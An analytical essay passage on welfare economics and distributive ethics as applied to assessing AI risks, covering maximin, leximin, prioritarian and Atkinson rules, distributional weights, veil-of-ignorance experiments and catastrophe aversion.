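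Another of his examples does not have this problem. A society can spend its surplus on advanced mathematics lessons for a gifted student who longs for them, or on training that would bring a severely disabled person only a minor benefit. The disabled person is worse off either way, so maximin and leximin both favor the training, even if many other people lost their higher education as a result.

Rawls thought that overriding the worst-off person's interests because others would gain more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource he does not own is not using him. Even if it were, denying the student something important to give someone else a trivial benefit would be a worse case of the same wrong. Harsanyi's argument seems stronger. A defender of the Rawlsian rule would do better to argue that the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, but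 would then have to explain why that claim always takes priority, however small the benefit.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things," and promised reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. That weakens the airplane example, which is an objection only to the rule for uncertain choices. Rawls answered the doctor example by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for such cases.

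In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defense "singularly inept." He pointed out that a country must also decide whether its health service should favor the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, and that this choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision must involve before the moral principle changes. This objection partly misses Rawls's distinction, which was between basic institutions and other decisions, not between large and small numbers of people. But a national policy on scarce treatment may well be part of a society's basic institutions, so Rawls still needed an answer. And if maximin applies only to basic institutions, Rawls's arguments do not support using it to rank individual risks in a risk assessment.

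Harsanyi did allow maximin a limited role as a useful approximation in work on income tax, where economists know little about exactly how much people benefit from money.

### What people choose behind a veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, with 2,508 participants, that tested what people choose when they do not know their own position. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with some members' fields much denser than others. In four of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other members were people, though they were bots. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, by helping in the densest fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants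 chose before they learned which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

The veil made people more likely to favor the worst-off. In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 37.6. The odds are the number of people who chose this principle divided by the number who did not. Two larger studies, including one in which participants played the harvest as a video game, found ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. The ratio was 4.5 in a study where participants were told they were playing with bots, which presumably have no interest in fair treatment.

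In the last study, the researchers replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results. They found no statistically significant effect of the veil. The study was one of the smaller ones, with 196 people in the analysis, so it may have missed a real effect. But the result could also mean that the word "disadvantaged" contributed to the effect in the other studies.

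The researchers also tested whether people stood by their choices by assigning each participant a new field and asking which principle they would choose now. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. Of those who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil and would now lose by it, only 29% kept that principle.

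The participants do not seem to have reasoned as Rawls's self-interested choosers would. In the first study, whether people cited fairness to explain their decision accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. People gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify their choice. But an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch supports the same conclusion. Weidinger and colleagues report that her participants gave the worst-off more priority behind the veil when their decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

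The studies, which recruited people in the United Kingdom and offered a harvest bonus of at most £1.50, show that many people there favor the disadvantaged when little money is at stake. They do not show how people would choose if helping the worst-off slightly meant large losses for everyone else, the kind of case in which Harsanyi thought maximin gives the wrong answer.

Participants also had only two principles to choose from. In laboratory work published in 1987 and 1992, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and their colleagues found support for a mixed principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the average. Suppose three people can have 6, 6 and 6, or 5, 10 and 15, or 2, 20 and 30. The first distribution is best under maximin, and the last is best under a rule that only maximizes the average. Under the mixed principle with a floor of 5, the middle one is best. A participant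 who preferred the mixed principle could easily have picked the assistant that helps the disadvantaged because it was the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering mixed principles in future studies.

With a floor, a risk assessor would first deal with any risk that could push someone below a certain level, then reduce total harm as much as possible. This avoids spending everything on tiny gains for one person. But the assessor has to decide where to set the floor, and people who accept the principle could still disagree completely about that.

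### The worst-off person and the worst possible outcome

Maximin over persons and maximin over possible outcomes are easy to confuse, because both involve choosing the highest minimum and Rawls discussed both. But they can lead to opposite choices, for example when a government can either keep a service as it is or replace it with an AI system that might fail.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
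| Keep the current service | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Use the AI system: it works | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Use the AI system: it fails | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The worst-off person has a well-being of 2 under the current service and at least 3 under the AI system, so maximin over persons favors the AI system whether or not it fails. But an assessor can be cautious about what might happen without caring how well-being is distributed. If she ranks outcomes by total well-being and then applies maximin over possible outcomes, she will keep the current service, because its worst total is 14 and the AI system's is 6.

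Maximin over possible outcomes is most plausible when nobody knows the probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner describes a choice between two options: the first will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either bring you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you would be wise to take the second. Gardiner supports precautions against a possible disaster when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

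The conditions are hard to meet for AI as a whole. Someone who wants to halt AI development to avoid the worst case cannot say she cares little about the gains if they include new medicines and higher incomes. Halting might also have a terrible worst case, such as a natural pandemic that better AI could have stopped. The forecasts of man-made epidemics in the earlier example are uncertain, but they do provide some probabilities.

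Sometimes a range of estimates is enough to decide without maximin. If safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent between $150 million and $5 billion of harm, they are worth buying whatever the probabilities within that range.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. The precautionary principle is weaker than maximin because it does not require a state to avoid the worst outcome whatever else it must give up.

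### Drawing the groups

No assessor can measure the well-being of eight billion individuals, so she compares groups instead. Which group is worst off depends on how she divides people. The table below gives invented well-being figures for eight people who differ in country, income and sex.

| | North, higher income | North, lower income | South, higher income | South, lower income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
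| Woman | 1 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Man | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 9 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 8.5 |

If the assessor groups people by country, the South is worst off, with an average of 7 compared with 10 in the North. If she groups them by income, people with lower incomes are worst off, and if she groups them by sex, men are. Both average 8, compared with 9 for the better-off group. A government that can protect only one group from AI scams would therefore choose southerners, people with lower incomes or men, depending on how the assessor grouped people.

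None of these groups includes the worst-off person, the higher-income northern woman who has a well-being of 1, perhaps because she is seriously ill. Protecting the South would help the southern woman with a well-being of 14 but not her. Grouping people by two characteristics at once also misses her, because the groups with the lowest averages for each pair are lower-income southerners (5), southern men (4) and lower-income men (5.5). The assessor finds her only by using all three characteristics, which leaves one person in each group. In a real population even these narrow groups would contain many people, and their averages could still hide someone like her.

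Assessors often use whatever categories their data come in. The figures on internet crime described earlier show that older people lose the most money, but a breakdown by age cannot show whether the victims left with the least to live on are disabled or speak little English. The group that loses the most is also not necessarily the worst off, because the Rawlsian rule depends on how people fare after the loss. An assessor applying the rule to groups should explain why she chose those groups, and report how many people fall below some stated level as well as each group's average.

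## The Samuelsonian rule, and whether every scheme reduces to one of the three

The utilitarian and Rawlsian rules each have a fixed formula, while in the Samuelsonian rule the assessor's stated value judgements determine the shape of W.

### What Bergson and Samuelson proposed

Abram Bergson introduced this kind of function in 1938, and Paul Samuelson clarified and defended it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). The Cambridge economists Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou had treated a community's welfare as the sum of its members' satisfactions. Bergson objected that facts alone could not determine social welfare, because any measure of it includes a value judgement.

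Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, explain how the two economists built the function. They began with a general function that gives a number to each complete description of who consumes what, where the number can depend on anything. They then added the Pareto principle, including Pareto indifference, which makes the number depend only on how well each person does by her own standards. This gives the form W(u₁, …, uₙ). Suppose an assessor thinks that secretly reading people's messages makes an outcome worse even if nobody ends up worse off. She can build that judgement into the general function but not into W.

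Samuelson did not say what the value judgements should be. He wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible" and that economists could properly study the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist." *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski 2025) takes this to mean that society, not the economist, is responsible for specifying the social welfare function.

This rule is easy to confuse with Samuelson's 1937 model of discounting, which economists still use. In that model, a person maximizes the sum of her own utility over the years, with each year counting for a fixed percentage less than the one before. The model covers one person's plans for herself, not how to weigh one person against another.

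### Whether preferences are enough

Bergson and Samuelson thought their social welfare function, W, could rest on people's preferences alone, without any measure of how much happier one person is than another. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that only a dictator's ranking meets a few modest conditions. Arrow argued from 1951 that the theorem was devastating for W, though he seems to have softened this view in the early 1980s, according to *The Death of Welfare Economics*.

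Samuelson replied that Arrow had answered a different question. Arrow's theorem applies to procedures that must work for every possible pattern of preferences. If three people rank three options and may declare ties, each has 13 possible rankings, so there are 2,197 patterns. Samuelson argued that Bergson's function needs only one of these, the preferences people actually have. Amartya Sen and Arrow answered that Samuelson wanted every society to have such a function, whatever its members preferred, so he had to consider all the patterns.

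In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, proved a version of the theorem that uses a single pattern. They assumed that the pattern is varied enough, that society prefers an option whenever everyone does, and that society is neutral, which means it must decide two choices the same way if the same people are for and against in both. Together these assumptions imply that one person is a dictator.

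An example with money shows why. Suppose Ana has $100, Ben has $10,000, and society approves a transfer of $50 from Ben to Ana, which Ana favors and Ben opposes. Now suppose their holdings are swapped and the same transfer is proposed. Their preferences haven't changed, so neutrality requires society to approve again, although the transfer now takes half of what Ben has. So once society sides with Ana in one dispute with Ben, it has to side with her in all of them.

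In his 1977 reply, Samuelson called the neutrality axiom "gratuitous" and doubted that Bentham, Kant, Sidgwick or Rawls would worry about a theorem that follows so directly from it. He was right, because anyone who cares about distribution will want to know who is poor before deciding on a transfer, and neutrality rules out using that information.

Samuelson still had to show that an acceptable function based only on preferences exists. He sketched one in 1977, thirty years after his book, and Fleurbaey and Mongin work out a similar one in full. Suppose Ana and Ben share 12 loaves and 12 apples. Ana gets 2 loaves and 8 apples, which she likes exactly as much as 4 of each, or a third of the food. Ben gets 10 loaves and 4 apples, which he likes exactly as much as 7 of each, or seven twelfths of the food. The score for this division is the smaller fraction, one third.

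The food score is a counterexample to Parks's conclusion that a Bergson function must either compare people's utilities or be dictatorial. It doesn't compare utilities, because it uses only each person's own view of which bundles are equally good, and it isn't dictatorial, because it stays the same if Ana and Ben swap names. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, since it violates Arrow's independence condition by making the ranking of two divisions also depend on how people feel about other bundles, such as 4 loaves and 4 apples.

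But the score does compare Ana with Ben, and someone has to choose the reference bundle. If it were 16 loaves and 1 apple, Ana might find her share as good as the whole bundle. If Ben cares only about the number of items, his 14 are worth fourteen seventeenths of it, so he is now the worse off. Samuelson accepted that there was "no avoiding such interpersonal judgments" in a complete ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that the critics never refuted the function, although they find Samuelson's defense of it confused. An assessor can therefore do without a common scale of happiness, but she still needs a way to decide who is worse off. Most later work assumes from the start that well-being figures are comparable.

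### The sum, the minimum and leximin

The utilitarian sum rises with each person's well-being, so it is a Samuelsonian function with equal weights. The Rawlsian minimum qualifies only if W may stay level when someone other than the worst-off person gains. Fleurbaey and Mongin allow this relaxation for the food score. With it, the utilitarian and Rawlsian rules are both special cases of the Samuelsonian rule.

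An assessor learns very little from this reduction, because almost any way of ranking outcomes by well-being is a special case too. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) give the general result in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. If the ranking is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in well-being never cause a sudden reversal, and a gain for everyone is always an improvement, then every outcome is exactly as good as one in which everyone has the same level of well-being. That level can serve as the outcome's score. For the earlier Policy A, which gave three people 1, 9 and 25, the equivalent equal level is about 11.7 under the sum, 9 under the sum of square roots, 6.1 under the product and 1 under the minimum. All four rules are Samuelsonian in the relaxed sense, but they score the policy very differently.

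Leximin does not fit the form, because no formula can express it as a single number. Suppose a formula could do this for two people. For any level t, leximin ranks an outcome with well-being levels t and t + 2 above one with t and t + 1, so there is a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of t cannot overlap, because raising the lowest level even slightly puts an outcome above both of the others. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible levels. This is impossible, because t can be any real number and there are more real numbers than fractions.

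The underlying reason is that leximin is not continuous. It ranks an outcome in which two people have 2 and 100 above one in which they have 2 and 3. If the 2 in the first outcome falls to 1.999, the ranking reverses, even though the other person still has 100.

This problem disappears if there are only a few levels. Suppose an assessor places three people in four bands and gives an outcome 16 penalty points for each person in the lowest band, 4 for each in the second-lowest, 1 for each in the third and none for anyone in the top band. Ranking outcomes by the fewest penalty points gives the same order as leximin, because one person in a lower band always adds more points than three people in the band above. An assessor who works with bands can therefore use leximin as an ordinary score.

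### From the sum to the minimum by degrees

The economist Anthony Atkinson gave his name to a family of functions that runs from the sum towards the minimum:

W = [u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ)

The well-being figures must be positive. The parameter γ sets how much priority the worse off get. At γ = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At γ = 1 it would divide by zero, but as γ approaches 1 the ranking approaches that of the sum of logarithms, which is the same as ranking by the product, the Nash rule from the earlier example. At γ = 2 the score is −(1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + …).

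Suppose there are four ways to introduce an AI service that affects Ana and Ben.

| | Ana | Ben | γ = 0 (sum) | γ = 1 (product) | γ = 2 | γ towards infinity (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 20 | −1.050 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 36 | −0.417 | 3 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 | −0.375 | 4 |
| Plan 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | −0.400 | 5 |
| Comes first | | | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |

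The value of γ determines how much one person's gain counts relative to another's. A small gain for someone at 5 counts 4^γ times as much as the same gain for someone at 20. That means it counts the same at γ = 0, 4 times as much at γ = 1 and 16 times as much at γ = 2. Plan 4 already comes first at γ = 4, so γ does not have to be infinite. For any two outcomes that leximin does not rank as equal, a large enough γ ranks them in the same order as leximin, but no single γ does so for every pair.

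Every member of the family with γ above 0 is a prioritarian rule. In general, a prioritarian rule adds up g(u₁) + g(u₂) + …, where g rises with well-being, but more and more slowly. The Nash product is also prioritarian, because it ranks outcomes the same way as this sum when g is the logarithm. Blackorby and colleagues also describe a weaker version that can handle negative well-being. It counts well-being above zero at face value and multiplies well-being below zero by a fixed number greater than 1. If that number is 3, a fall from 0 to −2 is as bad as a fall from 10 to 4.

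Rank-weighted rules order people from best-off to worst-off and give larger weights to those further down. Weights of 1, 3, 5 and so on give the ranking linked to the Gini index of inequality. Buchak's proposal to give more weight to people who are worse off relative to others is of this type. In the table, weights of 1 for the better off and 3 for the worse off give Plan 1 the highest score, 23. With weights of 1 and 7, Plan 4 scores highest, at 40. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and as the weights become steeper, the ranking approaches one based only on the worst-off person.

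### When only the sum or leximin survives

The prioritarian and rank-weighted rules show that a Samuelsonian function need not be utilitarian or Rawlsian. But several theorems from the 1970s come close to reducing the choice to those two if the assessor can make only limited comparisons between people.

The theorems share three background conditions. The rule must work for any set of well-being figures, the ranking of two outcomes must depend only on people's well-being in those two, and two outcomes must be equally good if each person has the same well-being in both. Together, these conditions mean that the well-being figures alone determine the ranking.

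Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) gave conditions under which only the utilitarian rule is left. Blackorby and colleagues present a slightly stronger version of the result, which needs less of the last condition here:

- Anonymity.
- Weak Pareto: a gain for everyone is an improvement.
- Comparable changes only: the ranking stays the same if we add a different constant to each person's figures, or multiply everyone's figures by the same positive number.

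The proof is short for two people. Suppose one outcome gives Ana 8 and Ben 2, and another gives Ana 7 and Ben 3. The last condition lets us subtract 7 from both of Ana's figures and 2 from both of Ben's. This leaves Ana with 1 and Ben with 0 in the first outcome, and the reverse in the second. These differ only in who gets which figure, so they are equally good by anonymity, and so are the original outcomes. The same method shows that any two outcomes with equal totals are equally good, and weak Pareto then ranks larger totals above smaller ones.

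This theorem should not worry someone who wants to give priority to the worse off. Its last condition assumes that the assessor cannot tell who is worse off, since adding a constant to one person's figures can turn the poorest person into the richest. If the assessor can compare only people's gains and losses, the only reasonable rule is to add them up.

Robert Deschamps and Gevers (1978) allowed the assessor to compare levels as well. For three or more people, they added these conditions to the background ones:

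- Anonymity.
- Strong Pareto: the Pareto principle in its full form.
- Separability: people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to it.
- Minimal equity: in at least one case, narrowing the gap between two people, by raising the lower and reducing the higher without reversing their order, does not make things worse.
- A common scale: the ranking stays the same if we add the same constant to everyone's figures, or multiply them all by the same positive number.

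They proved that any rule meeting all these conditions is either leximin or one that always ranks a larger total above a smaller one. The utilitarian rule is an example of the second kind, but others also break ties between equal totals. Some of these tie-breaking rules fail the conditions, so the converse of the theorem is false. Without minimal equity, a rule that gives absolute priority to the best-off also meets the remaining conditions. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that adding continuity leaves only the utilitarian rule, even without minimal equity.

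The other rules have to break at least one condition.

| Rule | Unaffected people make no difference | Ranking survives a new zero and unit | No sudden reversals | Any single gain is an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prioritarian | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

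Prioritarian rules break the common-scale condition. If we add 10 to every figure in the table of plans, the products become 330, 286, 252 and 225, and Plan 1 replaces Plan 2 at the top, even though only the scale's zero point has changed and everyone's life is the same. Some prioritarian rules keep the same ranking when the zero point changes, and others, including the Atkinson family, keep it when the unit changes, but among continuous sums only the plain sum keeps it in both cases. Blackorby and colleagues consider this an important advantage of the utilitarian rule.

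A prioritarian can answer that zero is not arbitrary. If zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, adding 10 to everyone's figures misdescribes their lives. Blackorby and colleagues themselves fix zero in this way when they compare populations of different sizes. This answer seems logically sound to me, but the assessor must then locate zero, which is difficult, and an error can change which plan ranks first.

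Rank-weighted rules break separability, because which of two options is better can depend on how well off an unaffected person is. Suppose Ana and Ben can have welfare levels of either 4 and 10 or 5 and 8, Chloe's level is the same either way, and the weights are 1, 3 and 5 from best-off to worst-off. If Chloe has 1, the first option scores 27 and the second 28, so the second is better. If Chloe has 20, the first scores 70 and the second 69, so the first is better.

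Some people will accept this because they think fairness depends on the whole distribution. It is harder to accept if Chloe died centuries ago. Blackorby and colleagues consider a much weaker condition, that a ranking should not depend on how well off the dead were if the choice cannot affect them. They prove that if dates of birth and lengths of life do not matter in themselves, this condition implies full separability. Someone who uses rank weights and counts everyone who ever lived would need to know how well off people were in the Bronze Age to decide how to regulate AI fraud.

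An assessor who accepts all of Deschamps and Gevers's conditions therefore has to choose between leximin and something very close to the sum. If she rejects a condition, she has many more options, and the table shows which condition she has to argue against.

### Distributional weights

Government economists rarely write down W, but some apply distributional weights to gains and losses in dollars. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) shows how to derive these weights from a social welfare function. For a small change, a person's weight is proportional to how much W rises when she gets an extra dollar. Under the utilitarian rule, that rise is the well-being she gains from the dollar. Under a prioritarian rule, the assessor multiplies that gain by the slope of g at her level of well-being, and g is steeper for people who are worse off.

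In the earlier example, the pensioner has $80,000, the investor has $4 million, and each doubling of wealth adds 10 points of well-being. An extra dollar adds 50 times as much to the pensioner's well-being as to the investor's, so her utilitarian weight is 50 times the investor's. Their well-being levels are 30 and about 86, so the Atkinson function raises her weight to about 144 times the investor's with γ = 1 and about 415 times with γ = 2.

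These figures depend on the assumption about doubling, which nobody can check directly. Hammitt reviews several ways to estimate how much an extra dollar is worth to different people and finds a strong assumption behind each:

- An analyst can assume that a small increase in the chance of survival is worth the same to everyone. If Ana would pay $500 for it and Ben $2,000, a dollar must be worth four times as much to Ana.
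- Life-satisfaction surveys require the assumption, noted earlier, that a step on the scale is worth as much to one person as to another, and also that all the steps are equally large.
- Choices about gambles or savings show how cautious people are, or how much they want steady spending. Neither shows how much well-being they get from money.
- Tax rates might reveal the weights if legislators chose them to maximize social welfare. But the rates would then combine the value of a dollar to each person with the priority that legislators give to the worse off.

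Hammitt concludes that analysts have to choose weights by judgement, even before they decide how much priority the worse off should get.

Weights can depend on age, sex, race, region or past disadvantage as well as income. They are compatible with anonymity if they only reflect how much well-being people gain and how well off they are. A poor group gets a higher weight because its members are poor, and anyone else in the same position gets the same weight. Anonymity fails if people get a weight just for belonging to a group. Suppose Ana counts double because of where she lives. If her well-being is 4 and Ben's is 9, the weighted total is 17, but if they trade places it is 22. W can still include such weights, because Bergson and Samuelson did not require anonymity. An assessor can use group weights to give priority to people who have borne more than their share of past harms, or to favor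 her own country.

She can also break anonymity by accident. If she gives everyone in a poor district the average weight for that district, a rich resident gets a higher weight than an equally rich person elsewhere.

Hammitt argues that among people with the same income, weights are likely to be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left to live. An assessor of AI fraud who used such weights would give less weight to a dollar stolen from a retiree than to one stolen from a younger person with the same income. This respects anonymity if the retiree would get less well-being from the dollar, but not if the assessor just thinks older people matter less.

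In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits. The government revoked it in 2025 and restored guidance from 2003, which does not endorse weighting, as Hammitt notes. Treating every dollar equally still implicitly weights people's well-being. In the example above, it values a unit of the investor's well-being 50 times as highly as a unit of the pensioner's.

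### A rule that permits anything

The obvious complaint about the Samuelsonian rule is that it allows any conclusion. Even Fleurbaey and Mongin, who defend the function against Arrow, consider it useless for policy decisions until someone specifies its shape. An official could also abuse this freedom, because some value of γ puts his favorite first, whichever of the four plans it is. Manski warns that economists sometimes choose welfare functions that justify the policies they want.

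The freedom has limits, since no function that rises with each person's well-being could rank an outcome of 4 and 4 above Plan 4. The better defense is that a stated function gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Within the Atkinson family, Plan 2 ranks first only if γ is between about 0.65 and 1.33, so an official who recommends it must think that a small gain for someone at 5 is worth between about 2.5 and 6.3 times the same gain for someone at 20. Critics can ask the official to justify that judgment, and can recalculate the ranking with a different γ.

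Analysts who don't state weights still face the problem of how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed approving policies whose winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In practice, this amounts to unweighted cost-benefit analysis, which favors rich people because they can pay more. Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice research that acknowledges such an analysis would recommend moving police officers from poor neighborhoods to wealthy ones. He also criticizes a 2023 report by the US National Academies that called for a "fair, equitable, and just" transition away from fossil fuels. The committee did not define these words or explain what to do if its goals for equity, employment and health conflicted.

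Stating the weights is therefore an improvement only if the assessor does it honestly. She should choose a range of values for γ before seeing the ranking, then report every value in that range at which the ranking changes.

### An experiment on the sum and the product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the sum or the Nash product. They asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. The uneven proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the even one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

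Some participants saw only numbers. Others also saw charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. When the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only numbers chose the proposal that was best by the product in 116 of 216 answers and the one that was best by the sum in 37. Each of the three groups with charts chose the product's proposal in 145 to 165 of 216 answers and the sum's in 24 to 38. Random guessing among three proposals would have given each about 72, so participants chose the sum's proposal less often than they would have by guessing, even when their chart showed the sum.

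These scenarios are much less informative about which alternative to the sum people prefer. Every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, and with three equal groups the product then ranks all possible distributions in the same order as leximin, so the answers support both rules equally. Moore and colleagues also used scenarios with outcomes drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101, where the rules can differ, and again found that people preferred the product to the sum. They also report a strong preference for the product over the minimum. They cite earlier work by Justin Bruner in which participants preferred the largest total to the Rawlsian minimum.

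The result also depends on measuring gains from the status quo. Some scenarios described extra years of life. If everyone would otherwise live to 80, gains of 1, 101 and 101 years produce lifespans of 81, 181 and 181, while gains of 51 years each produce lifespans of 131. The product of the lifespans is higher for the uneven proposal, so the Nash rule applied to lifespans chooses the same proposal as the sum. The wording may have mattered too, because "best compromise" suggests a proposal every group could accept. People might answer differently if asked which proposal does the most good.

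Moore and colleagues also found that the two rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 existing cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, and in 1,521 of 98,694 from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. In data like these, switching from the sum to the product would change fewer than 2% of decisions. The choice matters more when one group would get almost nothing, as in the scenario about medical costs.

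## Rare catastrophes against frequent harms among people alive now

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has to live with one of two dangers. Option A is certain to kill one person, picked at random. Option B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and otherwise harms nobody. Each person's well-being is 100 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Under both options, the expected number of deaths is one, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The only difference is whether the deaths come together. If 1,000 such towns all chose A, each would lose one person, whereas if they all chose B, on average one town would lose everyone.

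Someone who prefers A is averse to catastrophes, which means preferring many small accidents to one large accident with the same expected number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define one risk as more catastrophic than another if the expected deaths are the same but the possible death tolls are more spread out. They use "catastrophe acceptance" for a preference for the more catastrophic risk and "catastrophe neutrality" for indifference between the two. Option A always kills exactly one person, so its death toll has no spread.

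The table scores both options in eight ways.

| | Option A: one certain death | Option B: 1 in 1,000 chance that all die | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of well-being (utilitarian) | 99,900 | 99,900 | Tie |
| Lowest individual prospect (maximin, ex ante) | 99.9 | 99.9 | Tie |
| Lowest well-being in each outcome, then averaged (maximin, ex post) | 0 | 99.9 | B |
| Leximin on the worst possible outcome | One at 0, the rest at 100 | All at 0 | A |
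| Sum of square roots (prioritarian) | 9,990 | 9,990 | Tie |
| Square root of average well-being | 9.995 | 9.990 | A |
| Equally-distributed equivalent | 99.80 | 99.90 | B |
| Squared deaths (lower is better) | 1 | 1,000 | A |

As in the earlier coin toss, the Rawlsian rule's ranking depends on when the assessor identifies the worst-off person. The options tie ex ante, but B ranks higher ex post because A always leaves somebody at 0. An assessor who is cautious about possible outcomes, rather than concerned for the worst-off person, might instead apply leximin to each option's worst possible outcome. A then ranks higher, because its worst outcome leaves 999 people alive and B's leaves none.

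The square root also gives three answers. If a prioritarian assessor takes the square root of each person's well-being in each outcome, adds these up and averages over the outcomes, the result is a tie. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) defends both this kind of prioritarian sum and the utilitarian one for evaluating regulations that reduce the risk of death. If the assessor instead averages the town's well-being in each outcome before taking the square root, A comes first. Rheinberger and Treich point out that economists who study climate catastrophes do something similar when they model a whole society as one person who dislikes risk.

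The third answer comes from a proposal by Marc Fleurbaey. The assessor scores each outcome by its equally-distributed equivalent, the equal level of well-being described earlier, and averages the scores. Under A, the square roots of people's well-being average 9.99, so the equivalent is 9.99², or about 99.80. Under B, either everyone has 100 or everyone has 0, so the scores need no correction for inequality and their average is 99.90. B ranks first because it never leaves one person worse off than another.

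Giving more priority to the worse off strengthens the preference for B. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the Atkinson family. A's score falls to 99.0 at γ = 0.9, to 90.5 at γ = 0.99 and to 0 at γ = 1 or above, while B's stays at 99.9. An assessor who wants to protect the worst off can therefore end up strongly favoring B, the option that might kill everyone.

Even with the square root, the preference for B is not just a way to break ties. Fleurbaey's rule would accept almost a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing the whole town, and so nearly two expected deaths, to avoid one certain death. Squared deaths is more extreme in the other direction. An assessor who used it would accept 31 certain deaths to remove the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone, because 31² is 961 and B scores 1,000. The two rules turn out to be closely related. In this town, the equally-distributed equivalent is

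100 − 0.2 × (expected deaths) + (average squared deaths) / 10,000

so when two options have the same expected deaths, the rules always rank them in opposite orders.

A utilitarian rule settles how A and B compare, but an assessor who uses a Rawlsian or prioritarian rule must also say where risk enters the calculation. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that the same gap exists for weights on groups. If a planner weights two groups equally, a coin toss that gives one group 1 and the other 0 has the same weighted value as giving each group one half for certain. She may still care that the coin toss leaves one group with everything, but her choices among riskless outcomes do not reveal whether she does.

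### When everyone is indifferent

Every resident faces the same prospect under A and B, so any rule that ranks one option above the other violates Pareto indifference, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

Small changes to the numbers make the violation look worse. If B's chance of killing everyone rises to 1.5 in 1,000, all the residents prefer A, since their risk is 50% higher under B, but Fleurbaey's rule still ranks B first, by 99.85 to 99.80. If B's chance instead stays at 1 in 1,000 and A kills 20 people at random, each resident's risk under A is 2%, 20 times the risk under B, but average squared deaths are 400 under A and 1,000 under B. An assessor who minimizes average squared deaths would choose A even though every resident prefers B.

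The residents all use the same probabilities, unlike the two countries in the earlier example of an AI race, whose conflicting probabilities made their unanimity misleading. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* explains that when people share the same probabilities, an assessor can satisfy the Pareto principle both ex ante and ex post, and the utilitarian sum satisfies both.

Defenders of ex post rules can reply that the assessor knows somebody will certainly die under A, while the victim is indifferent between A and B only because she doesn't know it will be her. If she knew, she would want B. This is true, but the same information would make the other 999 residents want A, because they would be sure to live. Compared with their prospects under B, the victim would lose 99.9 points under A and the others would gain 0.1 points each, which also comes to 99.9. Fully informed residents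 would therefore disagree instead of being indifferent, and B is better only if the victim's loss counts for more than an equal total gain to the others. A prioritarian may think it does. The argument doesn't support squaring the number of deaths, because each victim of a catastrophe loses exactly as much as the single victim of A.

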